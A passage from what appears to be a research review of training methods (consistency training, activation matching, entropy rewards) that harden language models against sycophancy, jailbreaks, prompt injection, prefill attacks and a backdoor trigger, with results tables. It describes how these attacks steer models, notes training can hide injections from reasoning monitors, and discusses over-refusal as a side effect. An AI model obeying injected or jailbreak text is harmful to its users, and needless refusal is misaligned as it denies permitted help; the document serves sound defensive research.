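Han and colleagues tested OPCT against sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-30B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The training set had 14,222 pairs of exam questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion. Before training, the models gave the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. BCT-style SFT reduced this to 11.2%, and OPCT to 8.1%. The models sometimes chose the same wrong answer even without a suggestion, so training is unlikely to bring these rates to zero. The increase caused by the suggestion shrank further. On Qwen3-8B, for example, it was 10.3 points before training, 6.6 after SFT and 2.5 after OPCT.

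The models' written reasoning suggests that SFT failed to teach Qwen3-8B to keep to the right answer after identifying it. In one example, the question was which factor raises the risk of lung cancer, and the user attributed a wrong option to "a leading expert". The SFT-trained model cited the relevant clinical study and identified the right option, but then chose the expert's. The OPCT-trained model cited the same study and kept to the right option.

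BCT and OPCT performed almost equally well against static jailbreak attacks. These attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time against the untrained models, 0% to 4% against BCT-trained models and 0% to 1% against OPCT-trained models. With fewer than 100 test prompts per model, the small difference between the two methods could be due to chance. OPCT's advantage was clearer against attacks that adapt to the trained model.

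### What the training cost in ability

Han and colleagues cite a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, as an example of how much SFT can reduce a model's performance. Their jailbreak experiments include a larger drop. The table gives scores before and after jailbreak training on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), MATH-500 and a test of instruction following (IFEval).

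| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

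BCT almost destroyed gpt-oss-20b's abilities, so its perfect defence rate against static attacks on that model is worth little. OPCT did far better on the same model. But Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in maths under OPCT, which doesn't fit the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. All three models also became worse at following instructions, by 8 to 16 points.

The losses under BCT may be partly due to how the researchers ran it. In the jailbreak experiments, they trained on one stored answer to each of 100 harmful prompts for five to nine epochs, at ten times OPCT's learning rate. Irpan and colleagues trained on their larger set for one epoch, and Chua and colleagues mixed ordinary requests into theirs. OPCT sampled three to eight new responses each time it used a prompt. These experiments are good evidence that OPCT was better than BCT as each was run, but they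 don't establish how much of the advantage comes from using the model's own attempts. They also include no comparison with DPO or with RL on other rewards.

OPCT also takes longer, because the student generates new responses throughout training and the teacher scores them. In the sycophancy experiments, three OPCT runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50 in compute, while six SFT runs took 2.5 hours and cost about $9. At this scale, the extra time is likely to be a bigger drawback than the extra cost.

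### Giving the teacher extra information

The same method can teach a model to warn about a danger that it has learned about but would otherwise leave out. To do this, Han and colleagues gave the teacher more text than the student. For example, if a user asks how to cool an unventilated storage room with dry ice, the student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets the safety fact that dry ice needs ventilation because it releases carbon dioxide. Training then moves the student's answer towards the one the teacher would give with that fact.

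The researchers trained on facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, then tested on animals, children and the outdoors, so a good score couldn't come from memorising the training facts. OPCT beat SFT on two of three models and matched it on the third. On related questions with no hidden danger, two models answered at least as often as before training, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it refused to answer on a few topics.

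However, the scoring is lenient. On the dangerous questions, a plain refusal counts as a pass, even though the teacher's instructions told it to answer helpfully and add the warning. On the harmless questions, only a one-sentence refusal counts as a failure. The method also needs more human input here than it does for sycophancy, because it uses safety facts from health authorities and regulators. These facts are not gold answers to the users' questions, but they are knowledge from outside the training process.

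### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injections suit this approach because a developer who builds the training examples knows which text is the injection and can leave it out of the teacher's prompt. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B this way. The student receives a task and a document that contains an injected instruction. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the task and the clean document, and scores each token of the student's response with the same log-ratio that OPCT uses. The method uses no judge, reward model or gold answer, so it is self-supervised in the strict sense. The developers supply only ordinary tasks and a stock of instructions to inject.

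Scoring by token is especially useful here because a model often follows both the user's request and the injected instruction in one response. It might explain biodiversity, as the user asked, and then add a sentence about winter, as the document instructed. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and this response doesn't fit well as either because only part of it is bad. GRPO gives the whole response one score. With a score for each token, training can preserve the explanation and discourage the sentence about winter.

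The attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 1.3% on a set of six static attacks, where a case counted as lost if any of the six worked. The rate was 28.9% for an earlier defence based on DPO and 15.0% for GRPO with a model as judge. The advantage also held against an adaptive attacker. On AgentDojo, a test in which the model uses tools such as email and banking, the rate fell from 26.7% to 4.7%, although the training data contained no tool use. The GRPO model had a lower rate on this test, 0.7%, but completed fewer of the users' own tasks (82.5%, compared with 90.7%).

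SecOPD's average score on seven tests of usefulness was 88.1%, the same as the undefended model's. But when Peng and colleagues looked at 46 maths problems that only the undefended model had solved, they found that in 20 of them the trained model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. The method also needs a clear marker of which text is untrusted, and it doesn't address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) extends the idea to media other than text by erasing the injection in place, leaving the rest of the teacher's input unchanged.

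### Correct hints lose their influence too

Most of these tests use only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignores users would do well on them, even though real users are often right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested BCT and three related methods, though not OPCT, on a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. They took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, then added one that named either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds much less often, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

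This happens because a model best satisfies the training objective by ignoring the hint. OPCT has the same kind of objective, so it probably has the same effect. The researchers also tried targets that depended on whether the hint was correct, but these mostly weakened the protection against wrong hints. Building such targets also requires knowing the correct answer, which brings back the need for gold labels. Whether ignoring hints is a problem depends on the use. A bare "I think it's B" is no evidence in an exam, but a mechanic's guess about an engine probably deserves some weight.

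The position of the hint also mattered. Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. BCT usually protected well against hints in that position but much less well against hints after the answer options. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, the BCT-trained Llama model followed wrong hints more often than the original model did. Varying the position during training, as Chua and colleagues did, changes where the protection works, so a developer should test positions that the training left out.

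Another side effect of consistency training is that the model learns not to mention the wrapper it resists. The clean responses it trains on never mention the wrapper, because the model that wrote them never saw it. Peng and colleagues note that their model's reasoning no longer acknowledges injections, which could make attacks harder to detect for a monitor that reads the reasoning.

Rate-matching consistency training, one of the methods in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, uses RL to make the model give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it, and does not constrain the rest of the response. On the Llama model, it removed nearly all the influence of the trained kind of hint and depended least on position. On the Gemma model, some of the apparent resistance came from a preference for answer D. After training, that model answered D to 54% of questions that contained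 no hint, and a model that favours D will appear to resist any hint that names another letter.

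## Can training on internal activations do better than training on words?

BCT and OPCT both train on the model's responses. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, needs no response. It trains the model to compute the same internal numbers, called activations, when it reads a wrapped prompt as when it reads the clean one.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that ACT matches. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the activations at the prompt's final token determine the first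 word of the response.

Information only moves forward through the text, so a remark at the start of a prompt can affect the activations of everything after it, but a remark at the end can't affect the activations of the question before it.

### Copying activations from the clean prompt

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They used activation patching, which overwrites the activations in one run of a model with those recorded in another. They gave Gemma 2 2B exam questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. They patched every layer at every prompt token, but not while the model was writing its response.

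Full patching raised the share of wrong suggestions that the model resisted from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer in the middle of the model raised it only to 65%, probably because the suggestion could still influence the answer through the other layers. The researchers attribute the remaining 14% under full patching to ordinary mistakes and to the model attending to the suggestion while it answered.

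Patching requires the clean version of every prompt, which isn't available in a real attack, so it isn't a practical defence. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself.

### The training loss

For a clean prompt x and a wrapped prompt x̃, ACT minimises

loss = average over l and t of ‖ h(x̃; θ, l, t) − sg[ h(x; θ₀, l, t) ] ‖²

Here h is the list of activations at layer l and token t, θ is the model's weights during training, and θ₀ is its weights before ACT began. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. For example, the lists (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.6, 0.5) give 0.01 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.17.

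Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the clean activations as fixed. Without it, training could also reduce the difference between the activations by making the model process the clean prompt as it does the wrapped one, which would spoil the behaviour that ACT is meant to copy.

The loss covers only the tokens with which both prompts end. In this pair, they are in bold:

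- Clean prompt: **Which is larger, a lake or a pond?**
- Wrapped prompt: My brother says a pond. **Which is larger, a lake or a pond?**

The brother's remark has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so ACT ignores the activations at those tokens. The question is the same in both prompts, but in the wrapped prompt the remark can affect the question's activations, and ACT trains the model to remove that effect. When Irpan and colleagues tried matching all positions, training became unstable. Matching only the shared ending fixed this, but it makes ACT weaker against wrappers that add text after the request. If the remark came last, the shared ending would contain only the markers that the chat software adds after every user message.

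ACT relies as much as BCT does on the model behaving well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that both methods usually made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### ACT and BCT on the same attacks

The two methods performed about equally well against sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues trained five models with each method, and the share of wrong suggestions that each model resisted differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between ACT and BCT. ACT also raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 81.4% to 83.3%, although the training included no answers. The researchers suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant remarks may have helped the model use the relevant facts.

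The methods differed much more clearly on jailbreaks. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over the two sets of static attacks and the two sets of harmless prompts described earlier.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

ACT caused fewer needless refusals but left most of the attacks working, so it is hard to recommend as the only defence for this model. Its performance also varied a lot between models. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless prompts than before. On the newer Gemma 3 27B, ACT cut the rate only from 76.4% to 56.3%, while BCT cut it to 11.0%. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to detect harmful requests cautiously,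 so it misses many jailbreaks but seldom mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

BCT and ACT also produced different styles of refusal. Gemini's refusals after BCT were closer to a stock reply, as one might expect from training on exact words. After ACT, the model explained more, and it more often stayed in the role the prompt had assigned while withholding the harmful information.

### Different changes to the model

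ACT could in principle be an indirect way of doing what BCT does. To check, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each method and tracked both losses. BCT made the activations on clean and wrapped prompts less alike, although the model's answers became more consistent. ACT made the activations more alike but hardly reduced the BCT loss. The two methods therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal changes.

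The last row of the table shows that combining ACT and BCT gave no gain over BCT alone, despite the reasons above to hope that the combination would work better than either method. BCT may have dominated the training, because the ACT loss had a very small weight (0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT). The researchers kept it small because even slight pressure on activations can change a model's behaviour a lot. The experiment doesn't rule out a gain from a better balance between the two losses.

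Much of ACT's effect seems to come from changes to the early layers. When Irpan and colleagues let training change only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the model resisted 60% of wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when all the layers could change. Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly by copying the attention weights of ACT-trained models into the original models, one block of layers at a time. Copying either of two early blocks reproduced roughly half to three-quarters of the corrections that training had produced, while copying the last block reproduced at most 8%.

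### Six tokens are enough for reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, BCT has to train on hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. ACT uses only the prompt, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared the two methods on five small reasoning models.

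Their jailbreaks reworded the whole request, so the clean and wrapped prompts ended in different words. As a harmless example, a question about getting red wine out of a carpet might become a scene in which a butler rescues a rug. The only ending the prompts share is about six tokens of chat formatting, which are the same in every conversation. These tokens close the user's message, open the model's turn and, in these models, begin its reasoning.

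Matching so few tokens could work because they are the last ones the model reads before it starts writing, and by then their activations have drawn on the whole prompt. It isn't obvious that it would, though, since the model can still attend to the wrapper while it reasons.

Shah and colleagues trained each model on only about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 ordinary requests. For the ordinary requests, both halves of the pair were the clean prompt, so the loss penalised any change from the original model. They used the same data for BCT. The table gives the results on MMLU and on 98 new harmful requests with static attacks.

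| Model | Attack success: none / ACT / BCT | MMLU accuracy: none / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% / 2.4% / 51.0% | 60.9% / 57.4% / 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% / 0.0% / 18.4% | 80.3% / 75.0% / 79.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% / 11.2% / 14.3% | 69.6% / 66.9% / 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% / 1.0% / 0.0% | 75.9% / 70.1% / 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2% / 4.5% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 75.2% / 80.7% |

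ACT was far better on the two Qwen models. BCT did slightly better on Phi-4-reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, though these differences are small enough to be chance. Irpan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, perhaps partly because they trained on roughly ten times as many jailbreak pairs. BCT may need more examples than ACT to generalize.

The side effects were reversed too. ACT reduced MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and BCT by less than 3. The jailbreak experiments used only MMLU to measure usefulness, so they don't show how much over-refusal either method caused.

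Shah and colleagues also trained both methods on 500 prompt injections and tested them on three sets of static attacks. On the Qwen and Gemma models, both methods brought the average attack success rate on every set to about 7% or less, from between 24% and 77%. The other two models were harder to protect:

- On gpt-oss-20b, BCT was better on all three sets. On the set where the gap was largest, the rate was 4.4% under BCT and 29.6% under ACT, compared with 41.3% before training. BCT also preserved more of the model's accuracy on the same tasks without injections (86.0%, compared with 72.1% for ACT and 88.8% before training).
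- On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT had the lower rate on two of the three sets, but it reduced accuracy on tasks without injections from 69.6% to 6.7%. ACT kept accuracy at 66.8%, but between 16% and 34% of attacks still worked.

Neither method was better against static attacks for every reasoning model. ACT's advantage was more consistent against attackers trained on the defended model.

### A direction for refusal

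ACT takes effect before the reasoning begins, so the decision to refuse might already be made by then. To test this, Shah and colleagues recorded the reasoning that led the original model to comply with jailbreaks, then inserted it into the defended models as if it were their own. All five ACT-trained models refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT-trained models lost much of their resistance. ACT-trained Qwen3-8B still refused all 82 requests when the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer.

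The researchers then looked for the defence in the activations. At each layer, they took the ACT-trained model's activations at the shared tokens, subtracted the original model's, and averaged the differences over many jailbreaks. The result is a direction, a fixed pattern of changes that can be added to or subtracted from a model's activations at any strength. If ACT's defence consists mostly of this pattern, adding it to the original model should make that model refuse, and subtracting it from the trained model should undo the training.

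On Qwen3-8B, intervening with the direction at strength 10 raised the original model's refusal rate on jailbreaks from about 1% to 100% and lowered the trained model's from 96% to 1%. Adding the direction at that strength also made the original model refuse 21% of harmless prompts, so the effect was not specific to harmful requests. At half the strength, the original model refused no harmless prompts but only 61% of jailbreaks.

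The evidence is weaker for the other models. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, but its needless refusal rate was 56%. On Phi-4-reasoning, adding the direction produced many refusals, but the interventions also produced many empty responses. On Gemma-4-E4B, adding the direction raised refusals only from 7% to 34%, and subtracting it left the defence intact. On gpt-oss-20b, adding it made the model refuse about half the jailbreaks, but the other tests gave unusable output. A single direction per layer therefore describes what ACT taught two related models well, but at best partly describes what it taught the other three.

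### Matching attention and MLP states

ACT matches the running total after each layer. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead matched what happens inside the layers, using a separate method for each part.

Attention consistency training compares where the model looks. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token, each head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1. If a is a head's division of attention on the clean prompt and ã is its division on the wrapped one, the loss is

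attention loss = average over layers, heads and shared tokens of ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(ã ‖ m)

where m is the midpoint of a and ã, and KL is the divergence used in OPCT. Mathematicians call this combination the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose a head splits its attention 80/20 between "lake" and "pond" on the clean prompt, but 20/80 once the brother has spoken. The divergence is then about 0.19. It is 0 for identical splits and can never exceed about 0.69, which helped to keep training stable.

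MLP consistency training compares the intermediate values inside each MLP, which researchers often interpret as features that the model has detected in the text. With u for the clean values and ũ for the wrapped ones, the loss is

MLP loss = average over layers and shared tokens of 1 − (ũ · u) / (‖ũ‖ ‖u‖)

This is the cosine distance, which depends on the relative sizes of the values and not on their overall scale. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of 0, although their squared distance is 25. The MLP's weights stay frozen, so the model can reduce the loss only by changing what information its attention brings in.

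Gautam and colleagues compared these two methods with ACT and BCT on sycophancy and static jailbreaks, then on three new kinds of failure. In the first, the prompt begins with innocuous biographical facts about a notorious person, and the model adopts that person's identity and attitudes. In the second, a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. In the third, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and the model's replies sound increasingly distressed. Lower figures are better throughout.

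| Failure and measure | Before | BCT | ACT | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: extra choices of the suggested wrong answer, in points | 35 | 32 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Jailbreaks: attack success on ClearHarm | 35% | 36% | – | 27% | 37% |
| Biographical facts: model adopts a harmful identity | 93% | 0% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Prefill: extra compliance caused by the attack, in points | 36 | 0 | 80 | 36 | – |
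| Repeated rejection: highly distressed replies at turn 20 | 62% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |

The first two rows are averages over five models, and each of the others comes from a single Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The ACT result for jailbreaks is missing because the published tables are inconsistent about whether the researchers ran that test.

The three internal methods look far better than BCT against sycophancy, but BCT was unusually weak in these runs. It left Gemma 3 27B's vulnerability to ClearHarm almost unchanged, whereas Irpan and colleagues used it to cut the attack success rate on the same model by 65 points. The jailbreak training here used only 65 to 175 prompts per model, which may have been too few. When Gupta and colleagues compared the methods using each one's original settings, the ranking depended on the model. On Gemma 2 2B, BCT removed at least three-quarters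 of the influence of wrong hints of the kind used in training, while ACT and attention matching removed about half. On Llama-3.1-8B, BCT removed the least.

Attention matching had the best average result on jailbreaks, mainly because it roughly halved the attack success rate on ClearHarm for the two Gemma models. But it raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 6% to 27%. That model already refused nearly everything before training, so its rate had much more room to rise than to fall.

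On the biographical facts, BCT needed only 200 training pairs about one dictator to protect the model against 43 other personas. Training on facts about Gandhi instead worked just as well. MLP matching also stopped the model from adopting any persona, but when the facts described someone benign, it lowered the judge's rating of the model's values from 90 to 60 out of 100.

Only BCT was tested on a fourth problem, in which a model behaves well until a particular system prompt triggers harmful behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning. With that prompt present, 29% to 40% of responses were misaligned before BCT and almost none were afterwards.

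### When there is nothing to match

Prefill attacks are the clearest example of why internal matching can fail. The attacker's words come after the prompt and can't affect earlier activations, so the activations on the shared prompt are identical with and without the attack. The loss therefore starts at zero, and the model learns nothing. BCT could still compare the model's predictions at the attacker's words with its prediction for the clean prompt. However, its perfect score is partly due to labels, because Gautam and colleagues also mixed in some refusals from an existing dataset.

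ACT can nonetheless protect against prefilled text when it trains on reworded requests instead. Shah and colleagues trained models this way, and the models kept refusing after the researchers inserted compliant reasoning. The choice of training pairs seems to have mattered more than the kind of attack.

Repeated rejection causes a related difficulty because the wrapped prompt is a long conversation and the clean prompt is only its opening request, so most of the wrapped text has no clean counterpart. In the conversations counted in the table, the internal methods led to a larger share of distressed replies than no training, but so did ordinary instruction training, at 78%, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general.

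Gautam and colleagues also found that the three internal methods change the model in similar ways. On Gemma 3 4B, all three shifted middle-layer activations in much the same direction, while BCT shifted them in an unrelated direction. Combining two internal methods did not consistently reduce sycophancy further, which is unsurprising if they teach nearly the same correction. None of these combinations included BCT, so the question left open by Irpan and colleagues' combined run remains unanswered.

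The same forward flow of information may explain why the internal methods protect poorly against late hints. Gupta and colleagues trained only with early hints, and in their tests ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints at the end of the prompt. The model has already processed the question when it reads a late hint, so a correction that keeps the hint out of the question's activations acts too early to help. If ACT were trained with late hints, it would have only the formatting tokens to match, but Shah and colleagues' results with jailbreaks suggest that those could be enough.

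## Can a model's own confidence or judgement serve as the reward?

A confidence reward scores each response by how sure the model was while writing it, so unlike consistency training, it doesn't need a clean version of every wrapped prompt. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL). SIRL relies on the paper's finding that when a safety-trained model faces a jailbreak, its refusals tend to be more confident than its harmful answers.

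### Refusals have lower entropy

Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum runs over every token v, and P(v) is that token's probability. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, about 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely. SIRL averages the entropy over all the tokens in a response, so it can compare responses of different lengths.

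Shen and colleagues measured this average for four models over 1,000 jailbreak attempts.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

These gaps are between averages, and the entropies of individual refusals and harmful answers overlap considerably. The gaps are 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations wide. If both kinds of response follow bell curves of equal width, a random refusal is more confident than a random harmful answer only about 66% to 76% of the time. Entropy is therefore a useful but noisy guide to whether a single response is safe.

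The gap probably exists because refusals resemble each other. Safety training teaches a model a few ways of refusing, whereas a harmful answer can take many forms. Shen and colleagues give much the same explanation. They found the lowest entropy at words of refusal or warning, such as "I cannot", and the highest at words that signal compliance, such as "Sure". They conclude that models intrinsically "know" when to refuse, but the measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that the model is confident because it has seen the phrase often in training. Rewarding that confidence could make the model more likely to refuse requests that it should answer.

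### Turning entropy into a reward

In SIRL, a response's reward is the negative of its average entropy, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. Suppose the model responds to a jailbreak four times, with two refusals (entropies 0.4 and 0.5) and two harmful answers (1.1 and 1.2). The average reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.354. The refusals get advantages of about 1.13 and 0.85, and the harmful answers get about −0.85 and −1.13. Training therefore makes the refusals more likely, although no step checks which responses are refusals.

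GRPO divides by the spread within the group, so four harmful answers with entropies of 1.10, 1.11, 1.17 and 1.18 would get the same advantages as four answers whose entropies had proportionally larger gaps. Unless all the entropies are equal, at least one response gets a positive advantage, however bad the whole group is.

Shen and colleagues trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Peking University dataset, without its answers or labels. They report 15,000 prompts in the main text and 20,000 in the appendix. The lower figure may count only the prompts used to train the reported models, since 30 updates with a batch size of 512 come to about 15,000. As in RLHF, a penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

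### Results on prepared jailbreaks

For the main test, the researchers disguised 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreak methods. They prepared the attacks using the original Llama-3.1-8B and reused them on every trained model, so the attacks are static. The table shows average defence rates.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | RLHF | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% | 88.3% | 98.2% | 87.8% | 99.1% |
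| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6% | 86.1% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 87.9% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 86.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 99.9% |

SIRL had the highest defence rate on every model, though it beat DPO by only 1 to 4 points. Its lead might have been smaller if SFT and DPO had used cleaner labels. The SFT answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and apparently the DPO pairs did too. When another project checked that dataset, GPT-4o-mini judged most of the preferred answers unsafe. SIRL's defence rates varied more against three adaptive attacks, from 71% to 100%.

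One scoring method counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This could favour SIRL, which rewards predictable wording, but two language models acting as judges also ranked SIRL first.

SIRL did little harm to other abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 77.6% to 78.6%, whereas SFT cut it to 31.8%. SIRL's largest loss on any capability test was 2.3 points, in a comparison of conversational quality. None of these tests consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so they would reveal over-refusal only if it had spread to ordinary questions.

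### Other rewards and longer training

Shen and colleagues repeated the training with three other rewards. The first was SIRL's reward with the sign reversed, so that uncertain responses scored best. The second was random. The third favoured low perplexity, a measure that is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

| Reward | Defence rate: Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500: Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen2.5-3B |
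|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.3% / 84.7% | 49.0% / 66.3% |
| High entropy | 72.1% / 76.3% | 45.3% / 56.2% |
| Random | 85.2% / 84.9% | 48.6% / 60.7% |
| Low perplexity | 98.7% / 97.6% | 50.8% / 65.5% |
| Low entropy (SIRL) | 99.1% / 98.7% | 51.2% / 66.4% |

The random reward barely changed the defence rate, so practice on harmful prompts doesn't explain SIRL's gains. The perplexity result suggests the exact measure of confidence matters little. But none of these controls separates confidence about safety from confidence in formulaic wording. Rewarding formulaic text of any kind would have been a useful test.

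Reducing the drift penalty to one-tenth of its original strength raised the defence rate of Llama-3.1-8B to 99.7%, but lowered its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, by 5.6 points and its score on a coding test by 3.7. Shen and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to refusal patterns. Increasing the penalty to ten times its original strength limited the defence rate to 93.6%.

Longer training had a similar drawback. Maths scores rose at first, then fell as the models became more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions. The researchers therefore stopped after 30 updates, and they reported that the best stopping point was between 20 and 30 for all four models. A developer would need tests with known answers to find that point for a new model. Deciding when to stop would then rely on human judgement, even though the reward uses no labels.

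The stock refusal may contribute to over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on the reasons for refusing, without the usual refusal sentence, refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. SIRL, by contrast, moves models toward stock refusals. In the examples Shen and colleagues print, the trained model refuses in one or two formulaic sentences, and only one reply includes anything specific to the request.

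### When the confident response is the wrong one

SIRL compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. It therefore teaches refusal only where refusal is already the most confident option, and this helps only where refusal is also right. Both conditions depend on the prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset for studying harm, so choosing it amounts to giving thousands of prompts one rough label. On a mixture of everyday requests, the same reward could strengthen quite different behaviour.

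No independent replication of SIRL seems to be available. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which used a related reward. The researchers trained five small Llama and Qwen models on maths problems mixed with jailbreaks. The models answered each prompt 64 times, and responses that matched the most common answer earned a reward.

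Training usually improved resistance to jailbreaks. On one of the three jailbreak sets, for example, the attack success rate on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters fell from 41% to 3%. In three cases, most attacks worked before training. These cases are the most informative, because all three should have become worse if the reward only reinforced the most common behaviour. The attack success rate rose in just one of them, from 82% to 94%. It hardly changed in another (90% to 88%) and fell from 74% to 0% in the third.

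Khattar and colleagues attribute this to the method comparing answers only by their last token. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many ways, so refusals can win the vote even when they are in the minority. This is mildly encouraging for SIRL, since an entropy reward should also favour the more uniform behaviour. It is also a reason to doubt that either reward detects safety itself.

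Adding jailbreaks to the training made the models safer but lowered their maths accuracy by 1.5 to 14 points compared with the same training without them. One model often called a question "a classic problem" and answered 0, whatever the question was. The same reward can also make a model less safe, depending on the prompts. When the researchers mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreaks, the three models for which they show results became easier to jailbreak, probably because the reward now strengthened compliance.

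### Why the gains tend not to last

Most research on confidence rewards concerns maths, where errors are easy to count. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward that a model earns for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If β is the weight of the drift penalty, a full round of optimisation multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time would rise to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real updates cover only part of a round, but they move in the same direction. The paper extends the analysis to entropy rewards, which also sharpen the model's existing preferences.

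They then trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

On a large set of problems, training with a majority-vote reward initially matched training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Careful tuning only delayed this drop, to about 1,000 updates at best. Rewarding low average entropy, as SIRL does, eventually made the model repeat itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict. SIRL stops training long before 1,000 updates. The over-refusal seen late in its training may be an early form of the same decline, in which predictable text replaces useful text.

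*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that performance began to decline sooner. For about 20 updates, entropy rewards improved models that had only been pretrained, mostly by making them better at following instructions. Performance then fell, eventually below where it had started. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of course in reasoning. Models that already had instruction training gained little, apparently because their entropy was already low. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports clear gains on such models, so whether they benefit remains unsettled.

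It is also less of a problem for SIRL than for maths training. A maths reward should help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, whereas SIRL only has to make a model act more reliably on what its safety training taught it. Shen and colleagues make this argument themselves, and it is a good one for models that already refuse most harmful requests. But it gives no reason to expect a confidence reward to fill gaps in a model's safety training.

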